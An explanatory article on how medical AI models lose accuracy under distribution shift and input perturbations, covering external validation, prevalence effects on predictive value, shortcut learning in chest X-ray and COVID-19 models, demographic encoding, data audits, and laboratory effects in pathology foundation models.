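# Robustness of medical AI to changes in clinical data and to small changes in its inputs

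## What robustness means for a clinical model

A clinical model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a doctor's note, and returns a prediction, such as that the patient has pneumonia or will probably die within thirty days. Most clinical models now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the program to past cases instead of a person writing its rules. Robustness is a model's ability to keep predicting well when the data change. Some changes affect the data from all incoming patients, as when a hospital replaces its scanners. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use (much of the medical literature says "dataset shift"). A perturbation is a change to a single input, such as blur in one photograph.

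In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on patients from elsewhere. About twenty years later Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could design a diagnostic program on one site's data that would work at others, because surveys had shown how much the frequency and presentation of disease differ from place to place. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) recount this history in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* and conclude from it that developers should normally expect a model to fail at a new site, however carefully it was trained.

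### Why a good held-out score may not travel

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome of interest. Training searches a family of candidate functions for the one, f, with the smallest average error on the n patients in the sample:

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here L is a loss, for example the squared difference between prediction and truth. A hospital cares instead about the expected loss over future patients. Nobody can compute that, so the sample average serves as an estimate. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) that this substitution assumes future patients come from the same population as the sample.

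A model's score on its training patients overstates how well it will perform on new ones, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of those particular patients (overfitting). Developers therefore hold back a random part of the sample, the test set, and measure the error there. This detects overfitting but cannot detect a distribution shift, because the training and test patients come from the same population, with the same scanners and referral habits.

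Dockès and colleagues illustrate the gap with the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a competition to predict from a CT scan whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people scanned were smokers, and the selection criteria excluded those with recent illnesses such as pneumonia. A winning score on held-out scans from that collection is little evidence of how the model would perform on a patient who has just recovered from pneumonia, whose lungs might show features that the model mistakes for cancer. More scans of the same kind of people would not help, because the error is systematic.

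The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from institutions that supplied no development data. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms tested this way. Performance fell for 70 of them, including 21 that dropped by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the fall. The external test sets tended to be small and the studies varied widely, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but it is hard to dispute that performance usually fell.

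A small average drop in performance on external data can hide wide variation between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a review from September 2026, gives a pooled sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of 0.92 for studies with only internal validation and 0.90 for those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the externally validated studies, the range in which the result of a further study should fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. The interval is wide partly because it is based on only nine studies. Even so, the 0.90 is of very little use to a hospital about to adopt such a model. External validation can also miss a fault that all the datasets share. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, every dataset will under-represent them.

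### The measures of performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it is the figure that matters most to a doctor looking at an alarm.

Most models return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not depend on this choice. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

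A model can keep an acceptable AUROC on new data and still perform badly at the threshold in use. *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model* (2021) describes a model that looks for lesions in images from a swallowed camera. Its AUROC fell from 0.998 in internal testing to 0.922 in external testing. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, specificity fell from 98.7% to 76.0%, so the share of normal images wrongly flagged rose from 1.3% to 24%.

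AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Halving all the model's probabilities would not change the ranking of patients, and so would not change the AUROC, but every predicted risk would be half what it should be. This matters when a guideline recommends treatment at or above a certain level of risk.

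### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) imagine a prostate cancer model developed mostly on younger men and then used in a hospital on older ones. Age changes the size and appearance of the prostate, so the scans differ, but a given appearance may still carry the same risk. The scanner in their example also changes, from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine to an ordinary 1.5-tesla one. Castro and colleagues call this second change "acquisition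 shift" and treat it separately because the anatomy is the same and only the image differs.

Inputs usually seem to shift between hospitals. In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (2023), a classifier using 20 clinical variables predicted which hospital an intensive-care patient came from with a mean AUROC of 0.94. If the patients had been alike across hospitals, the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

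Whether this shift does harm depends on the model. A model that has learned P(y | x) correctly across the whole range of patients should still work on the new population, but one that is too simple may fit well only for the kinds of patients who were common in the training data. Dockès and colleagues tested this by predicting who smoked in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Models trained on younger people did worse on older people, and a flexible model beat a linear one with or without the shift. Giving more weight to training examples that resembled the target population helped the linear model but hurt the flexible one. Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the training data, such as women in a sample of only men.

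The definition is disputed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) argues against requiring P(y | x) to stay fixed, because an unmeasured factor that influences both inputs and outcome can change both at once. For real hospitals, it is probably safer to assume that P(y | x) can change.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(y), the share of patients with the condition, while the condition looks the same in those who have it. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 cases in the Duke University test set were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

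The arithmetic surprises most people who meet it for the first time. Take a model with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90 and 1,000 patients, of whom 20% have the disease. The model flags 180 of the 200 sick patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so positive predictive value is 180/260, or 0.69. Now let prevalence fall to 2%. The model flags 18 of 20 sick patients and 98 of 980 healthy ones, and positive predictive value is 18/116, or 0.16. In general:

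PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed, yet more than four in five alarms are now false. Calibration is also worse, because a model that still assigns its alarms a probability of 0.69 overstates the risk more than fourfold. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities, but reducing the false alarms also requires raising the threshold, which lowers sensitivity. The example assumes that cases are as easy to detect at the second hospital as at the first. But Lasko and colleagues point out that a "disease" often consists of several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a different mix can raise or lower sensitivity.

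The third kind, often called concept shift, is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same inputs now imply a different outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was trained on data from before the vaccines. It would dangerously overestimate the risk after vaccination became widespread. In a 2021 letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a slower change, in which models of cardiovascular risk lost their calibration as statins came into use. Concept shift is the hardest kind to handle. A hospital can detect a change in inputs from the inputs alone, but to detect concept shift it needs the outcomes, which arrive later and may need a doctor to label them.

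### Expected, unexpected and deliberate change

Developers can foresee that a hospital will buy a different scanner, that some laboratory values will be missing, and that coding systems will be revised. When American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell in frequency by more than 20%. That figure comes from an analysis of claims from over 18 million adults, which Finlayson and colleagues cite in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Because the date of a coding change is public, developers can test for its effects and retrain their models in advance.

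Nobody had that chance with the pandemic. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and the alert was giving false alarms. Software faults can be just as unexpected, such as when a routine update to the record system redefines a variable without warning. Some planned changes also have unexpected effects. One model of deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the data software was changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements in a subtly different way. The researchers who traced the problem had to modify the model's inputs to restore its performance.

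An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. A hospital can estimate how often accidental changes such as blur and noise occur, and how well the model performs on average when they do. Good average performance does not guarantee protection against an attacker, who looks for the input on which the model does worst, however rare such inputs are in ordinary practice.

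### Robustness is not insensitivity

A doctor wants a model that ignores changes without medical meaning and responds to changes with it, even when the meaningful changes are smaller on the screen. Stability alone is not enough, since a program that answered "no disease" for every patient would give the same answers on any scanner and be useless. A melanoma detector, for example, should ignore surgical ink on the skin but not a few dark pixels at the edge of a mole. Winkler and colleagues gave a commercial detector the same skin lesions before and after marking with a surgical pen, and its specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking.

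How a model should respond to a changed input also depends on the task. If a photograph of a mole is mirrored, the diagnosis should stay the same, which Castro and colleagues call invariance. When a model outlines a tumour on a scan, mirroring the scan must also mirror the outline, which they call equivariance. Developers can build either property into a model by adding suitably altered copies of the training data.

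Cases are harder when doctors would disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Agniel and colleagues, also in the supplement, found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. A doctor who orders a blood count at three in the morning is probably worried, so the timing carries information about the patient. It carries much less once the hospital adopts a standard bundle of tests for everyone. Some researchers would call such a feature a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the development data but has no medical bearing on it, like the make of the X-ray machine. Lasko and colleagues disagree. They argue that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why, and that removing every pattern that varies between sites would make a model more stable but less accurate, perhaps disastrously so. The UK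 Biobank experiment gives their worry some support. When Dockès and colleagues removed the influence of age from the inputs, predictions got worse in every configuration they tried.

### What researchers have tested

The word "robust" covers more than distribution shift and adversarial attacks. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) screened 6,920 records and kept 274 studies. Because one study could cover several models, data types and notions of robustness, they counted 526 combinations of these and sorted them into eight concepts.

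| Concept | Example |
|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Noise, blur, rotation or compression of an image |
| Missing data | A laboratory value, or a whole type of data, absent at the time of use |
| Label noise | Disagreement among the experts who supplied the training diagnoses |
| Imbalanced data | COVID-19 records with 11% deaths and 89% survivors |
| Feature extraction and selection | Image measurements that vary with the contrast of an ultrasound scan |
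| Model specification and learning | Results that depend on settings chosen before training |
| External data and domain shift | Other care settings, age groups or CT protocols |
| Adversarial attacks | Medical terms swapped in a clinical note to change the prediction |

Input perturbations were the most common concern, at 27% of the combinations, and imbalanced data the least common, at 3%. The focus varied considerably with the type of data. Adversarial attacks made up 22% of the work on images and 7% of the work on physiological signals such as heart tracings, and Balendran and colleagues found only one study of such attacks on clinical notes. Missing data accounted for 20% of the work on clinical data. Label noise came up most with images (23%). The robustness of feature choice was a frequent concern for measurements derived from images (33%) and for "omics" data such as gene sequences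 (22%).

These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, partly for convenience. Images suit adversarial tests better than tables of blood results do, because an image can be changed without looking different to a person, and large public collections of chest X-rays lead more researchers to study the lungs. The fact that only one study had attacked clinical notes is therefore not evidence that models of clinical notes are safe from attack. Balendran and colleagues also searched mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so they will have missed studies that used "stability" or "reliability" instead.

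Their search ended in March 2023, when there was little to find on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, covers language-model robustness tests published between January 2023 and September 2025.

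## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some hospitals to detect pneumonia, then tested them on X-rays from others (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). To their knowledge, nobody had tested an X-ray model this way before. Their 158,323 X-rays came from three American sources with very different patients.

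| Source | X-rays | Mean age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films from radiology reports also counted a film as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the 34.2% pneumonia rate probably reflects a looser definition as well as sicker patients.

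The team trained one network on each of the two large collections and a third on both together, and kept Indiana for testing. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Held-out films from the same source | Films from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons with outside hospitals, the score was significantly lower than at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The exceptions were the two networks that were each trained on one hospital's films and tested on Indiana's, where the test had little statistical power because only 39 films showed pneumonia.

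The joint network's 0.931 is largely a product of how AUROC works, so it is not a good argument for pooling data. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, about the same as the single-hospital networks. It scored higher on the mixture because a random pair of films, one with pneumonia and one without, usually comes from two different hospitals. If the test films had the same prevalence as the full collections, about 92% of the pneumonia films were from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others were from the NIH. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, and guessed within each hospital, would score halfway between those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this ranking and got 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

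That advantage disappeared at Indiana. When the threshold was set on each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the joint network wrongly flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled data and 77% at Indiana. Pooling did not obviously make the network worse, since its score of 0.815 at Indiana was the highest of the three networks, though with a wide margin of error. But a hospital that had seen only its score of 0.931 on the pooled data would have expected far too much from it.

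### How training rewards a shortcut

A network can learn a shortcut even if nobody makes a mistake. For each X-ray, the network outputs a probability p of pneumonia, and the label y is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce this loss, and each X-ray pushes its own log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), up or down in proportion to y − p.

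Suppose the joint network has learned only the overall prevalence, about 10%, and outputs p = 0.10 for every film. The average push is then 0.34 − 0.10 = +0.24 on Mount Sinai films and 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 on NIH films. Any feature that separates the two hospitals is therefore pushed in the same direction in batch after batch. One such feature is the metal letter that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark the patient's left or right, because hospitals use different letters. A faint shadow in the lung is harder to detect and varies more between patients, so the network will probably learn it more slowly.

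These pushes cancel out only when the network's average prediction matches the prevalence at each hospital. If pneumonia looks the same at both, the prediction with the lowest loss is:

log-odds of pneumonia = log-odds at that hospital + evidence from the lungs

The evidence is the log of how many times more likely such lungs are in a patient with pneumonia than in one without. The first term, the log odds of pneumonia at the hospital, is log 43 higher for Mount Sinai than for the NIH, so for the same lungs the odds of pneumonia are 43 times as high if the film is from Mount Sinai. By Bayes' theorem, this is correct for the pooled data. It is also correct for the held-out films, so the shortcut improves test results too. At a third hospital the network still adds a first term, but its size depends on which training hospital the new films resemble.

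If this account is right, recognising the hospital should give a model no advantage when both hospitals have the same prevalence. Zech and colleagues tested this with five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only how the cases were divided between the hospitals varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on pooled test films | AUROC at Indiana |
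|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in prevalence between the hospitals grew, the network scored higher on pooled data and lower at Indiana. When prevalence was equal, the two scores were nearly the same. The Indiana figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), so it is hard to say how much the shortcut reduced real performance. There is much stronger evidence for the gap between the two columns.

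### Identifying the hospital and using it

The team trained a separate network to identify which hospital a film came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films. The metal letters helped but were not necessary. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. This may be because hospitals process and compress their images differently.

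Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai films came from an inpatient or from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's films with black and white inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. *The Case for Local AI Development* defends the view that hospitals should train their own models, in the case of software that screens southern African ex-miners for tuberculosis and silicosis. Mount Sinai's films are a problem for this view because local training removes the differences between hospitals, but a model can still learn the differences between departments.

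A separate network was trained to identify the hospital, so its success does not show that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. Even if the pneumonia network also represented the hospital internally, its last layer might have given that information no weight. Similarly, a radiologist can usually recognise her own hospital's films, but this does not show that she uses their lettering to make diagnoses.

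Showing that a model uses the hospital to make its prediction requires changing the hospital and seeing whether the prediction changes. The prevalence experiment does something close to this at the training stage. It is good evidence, but the network may instead have learned to detect the kind of pneumonia seen at Mount Sinai. In the 9.9% / 0.1% cohort, nearly all the training examples of pneumonia came from that hospital's older and sicker patients, under its looser labels. A network that had learned to detect that kind of pneumonia might also do well on the pooled X-rays and badly at Indiana.

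The cleanest test would be to X-ray the same patients on both hospitals' equipment on the same day, so that only the source of the images differed, but the extra radiation would be hard to justify just to test a model. A more practical test is to edit existing X-rays, changing the hospital's marks but not the lungs, and compare the effect on the model's output with that of equally large edits elsewhere in the image.

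### COVID-19 models and the side markers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee made such edits in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately, but these groups had taken their positive and negative films from different places. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of this kind from 408 positive films, which a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative films from the NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources then matched the label perfectly. In the equation above, the first term becomes plus or minus infinity, and the network can reach a very low loss without any evidence from the lungs.

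The researchers also built a second dataset that seemed fairer because its positive and negative films came from the same region of Spain. However, the 96,270 negative films came from one hospital, and the 1,596 positive films came from several hospitals in a different period.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset reached an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out films from that dataset. On films from the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, losing about half of the margin over chance. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The team also considered whether the gap arose because the journal figures showed more obvious disease than the Spanish films, many of which came from people who had only tested positive. The gap persisted when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist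 had noted signs of COVID-19.

The team used two methods to find out what the networks were using. The first was saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on the journal figures, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. The second method was a generative adversarial network that learned to redraw negative films to resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The redrawn films had denser lungs, a real sign of the disease, but many also had different side markers and altered borders.

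A saliency map only estimates what the classifier uses, and the redrawing network learns how the datasets differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited films directly. In one pair, they exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative film. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about an even chance. For the positive film they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so the classifier still labelled it positive. At most a handful of 1,000 random swaps of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative film, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive films. The log-odds rose by about 6.5, which was not enough to change the classification. These are single examples, and a film with a pasted patch is not a natural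 image, but they show that the classifier responded to something other than the lungs.

Some shortcuts also work at the new hospital, so an external test does not expose them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about as well on outside films as on films from the source they were trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that has learned to recognise men will keep some of its accuracy. The shoulders also differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in the same way in both datasets. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. That may well be right, but they did not measure how much each of these shortcuts contributed.

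How people collect the data seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one particular shortcut. In COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, these networks could separate positive from negative films by sharpness and by contrast, but they could not do so in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This rules out only the shortcuts the networks tested for, and the three datasets may contain others.

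### Age, sex and race as shortcuts

Neural networks can infer a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a chest X-ray far better than radiologists can. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether disease models use this information and whether removing it helps. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston to predict one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no finding.

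To see what a model had encoded, Yang and colleagues froze it and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's demographic group from its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the film. The embeddings held a lot of demographic information. Models whose embeddings held more of it tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label. The differences between age groups were as large as 30 percentage points. This is better evidence that models use demographic information than its presence in the embeddings alone, but it is still a correlation across models, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode a patient's group without using it.

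They then tried several corrections. One gives more weight in training to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Another trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the embedding and penalises the main model whenever the guess is correct. The corrections worked well on new X-rays from Boston. The share of enlarged-heart cases that an uncorrected model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. The corrected models eliminated this gap with about the same AUROC.

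The corrections did not carry over reliably to films from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was less consistent. For five of 16 combinations of label and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For three more, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. This seems to happen because a model's performance worsens more for some groups than others at a new hospital. For example, a model trained on films from Stanford wrongly declared men and women healthy at nearly equal rates. On Boston films, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

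Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model when a developer has no data from the new hospital. On average over 42 settings, the models with the least demographic information in their embeddings had smaller gaps between groups on data from other hospitals than the models with the smallest gaps on the original data. In *Drop the shortcuts*, training on altered copies of the images also improved fairness and made demographics harder to detect. For the "no finding" label, however, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration between groups. Some demographic information is also medically relevant, as sex is to breast cancer, so removing all of it would be a mistake for some diseases.

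Newer and larger models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluates a chest X-ray foundation model on five public datasets from several countries. The model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and its errors consistently differed more between groups than those made by board-certified radiologists. Its embeddings also contained substantial information about race.

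### Auditing the training data

All these studies found shortcuts after someone had trained a model. A data audit looks for them in the training set. G-AUDIT, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2026, ranks the attributes of a training set by how useful and how detectable they are. The same group had introduced this approach in an earlier method for images. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, define the utility of an attribute A, such as the hospital, as its mutual information with the label Y:

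MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of its uncertainty, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left once the attribute is known. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH films, knowing the hospital reduces the uncertainty about pneumonia by a third, from about 0.48 bits to 0.32. In the cohort with equal prevalence, knowing the hospital would not reduce the uncertainty at all.

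Detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the image. A network can predict an attribute that isn't visible in the image if the attribute is correlated with the diagnosis. Pavlak and colleagues showed this by assigning labels for an imaginary artefact to photographs of skin lesions, more often to malignant ones, without changing the photographs. Networks still predicted the artefact well above chance because they could recognise malignancy. The audit therefore measures the information that the network's guess Â shares with the true attribute A among images with the same diagnosis Y, written CMI(Â; A | Y). For the imaginary artefact, this was indistinguishable from zero.

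They next added real artefacts, such as noise and image compression, testing 36 combinations of artefact type and strength of association with malignancy. The audit detected the artefact in 32 of them. The four it missed involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable did more damage when the team reversed the association in the test images. Among the unaltered attributes of a public skin-lesion collection from two sites, the audit ranked image source as the greatest concern, ahead of skin type, rulers in the photograph and surgical ink.

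This kind of audit can reveal a risk that nobody suspected, and the result applies to any model trained on the same data. But it can only rank recorded attributes, so it would have missed the inverted films at Mount Sinai unless the records included the department, the scanner or the colour scheme. It measures association, so a person still has to decide whether an attribute is medically relevant, which is why Pavlak and colleagues left age and sex out of their ranking. The audit also doesn't examine the diagnostic model, so a highly ranked attribute should still be tested with the editing experiment.

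*ShortKit-ML* is a toolkit that audits a finished model by running several shortcut detectors on its embeddings. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of twelve detectors raised false alarms, but a rule that required at least seven to agree raised none. On 1,491 chest X-rays from Boston, the toolkit showed that the embeddings of a recent model, RAD-DINO, separated male from female patients almost completely. This is evidence that the model encodes sex, but a diagnosis based on those embeddings might or might not depend on it.

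## Pathology models that encode the laboratory and the scanner

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Many hospitals now also scan the glass slides so that software can examine the images. Like chest X-rays, these images carry traces of the place that produced them. Researchers can measure the scanner's effect by scanning the same slide on different machines. The same experiment is hard to justify with X-rays because it would expose patients to extra radiation.

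### From tissue to embedding

A laboratory soaks the tissue in formalin to stop it decaying and sets it in paraffin wax. A technician shaves off a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lays it on glass and stains it, because unstained tissue is almost transparent. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns the nuclei of cells blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink (together, H&E). A scanner then photographs the slide at about a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre per pixel.

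Each step in preparing and scanning a slide affects how the image looks. The time in formalin affects how the tissue takes up dye, and a thicker slice holds more dye and looks darker. Laboratories use different staining recipes, and the colours drift even within one laboratory as it opens new batches of dye. Scanners differ in colour response, sharpness, compression and the software that processes the image. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, also lists differences between the patients themselves, which are hard to separate from the technical ones when each hospital has its own laboratory.

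A change of scanner alone can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested a standard detector of dividing cells on images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Detectors had an average F1 score of 0.683 when trained and tested on images from the same scanner, but 0.325 when trained on images from a single different scanner. (F1 is 1 only if the detector finds every dividing cell and raises no false alarms.)

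In 2021 developers usually trained a separate network for each task like this one. Most now start from a foundation model. Software cuts the scanned slide into square tiles, typically 256 pixels wide, and the model turns each tile into an embedding of 512 to 2,560 numbers, depending on the model. To predict something about the whole slide, such as the grade of a tumour, a developer averages the tile embeddings, or combines them with a small network that learns how much weight to give each tile, and then trains a classifier on the result. The foundation model usually stays frozen, so every classifier built on it inherits whatever the embeddings contain.

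Developers train the foundation model on unlabelled slides, as many as 3.1 million for a model called Virchow2. In the most common method, two copies of the network receive different crops of one image, and training pushes their outputs to match. The crops share a stain and a scanner as well as a tissue, so representing the stain makes the outputs easier to match. Developers randomly alter the crops' colours to discourage this, but the results below suggest that these changes are not enough.

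A pathology foundation model learns to encode the laboratory without being trained on diagnoses, whereas the pneumonia networks learned to recognise the hospital because it helped them predict pneumonia during training. A classifier trained on the foundation model's embeddings can then use the laboratory as a shortcut.

### Counting a tile's neighbours

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compared ten public foundation models to find out how strongly the laboratory shapes their embeddings. The comparison used 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American archive of tumour samples. The tiles covered five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five centres, with ten slides for each of the 20 available combinations of cancer type and centre, and ten tiles from each slide.

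If two embeddings point in similar directions, the model represents the two tiles as similar. For every tile, de Jong and colleagues found the k tiles with the most similar embeddings, with k = 50, and counted two things over the whole dataset:

R_k = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

They called this ratio the robustness index. A model that ignored the laboratory and grouped tiles by tissue would have an index far above 1. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow and UNI2-h both scored 0.93, and UNI scored 0.88. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the older Phikon's 0.84. Each cancer type comes from a different organ, so grouping by tissue only requires distinguishing breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach. Yet in nine of the ten models, a tile's 50 nearest neighbours were more likely to share its laboratory than its organ.

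An index near 1 is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy. In this dataset, two random tiles have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and a 21% chance of sharing a centre, so embeddings made of random numbers would also score about 1. The models' embeddings were far from random, since a logistic regression trained on them identified the centre of 93–99% of tiles, depending on the model, and the cancer type of 69–83%. With Virchow2's embeddings it identified the centre of 96% of tiles, so that model also encodes the laboratory, but the laboratory has less influence on which tiles lie close together.

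As with the X-rays, a model may encode the hospital without this affecting its predictions. De Jong and colleagues tested for an effect with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a tile the most common class among its closest labelled tiles. When the classifier is wrong, the neighbours with the wrong class caused the error, and their origin can be checked. The team did this for breast and colon, the two types with slides from all five centres. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the tile's own centre. The share was higher for every model, and above 95% for the closest misleading neighbours in Phikon-v2. The team calls misleading neighbours from the tile's own centre "same-center confounders".

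A nearest-neighbour classifier uses every part of an embedding, though, whereas a trained classifier might learn to disregard the part that encodes the laboratory. The team therefore tested a logistic regression and found that it made more errors on the tiles that nearest-neighbour classifiers had often got wrong because of the centre. This is weaker evidence, because both kinds of classifier would probably misclassify a tile with little recognisable tissue, whatever the role of the laboratory.

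### PathoROB and the hospital behind a wrong diagnosis

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues expanded this work into a public benchmark called PathoROB in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026). According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the project with the company Aignostics, the benchmark has about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes. All 20 foundation models in the study had robustness deficits, and simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy.

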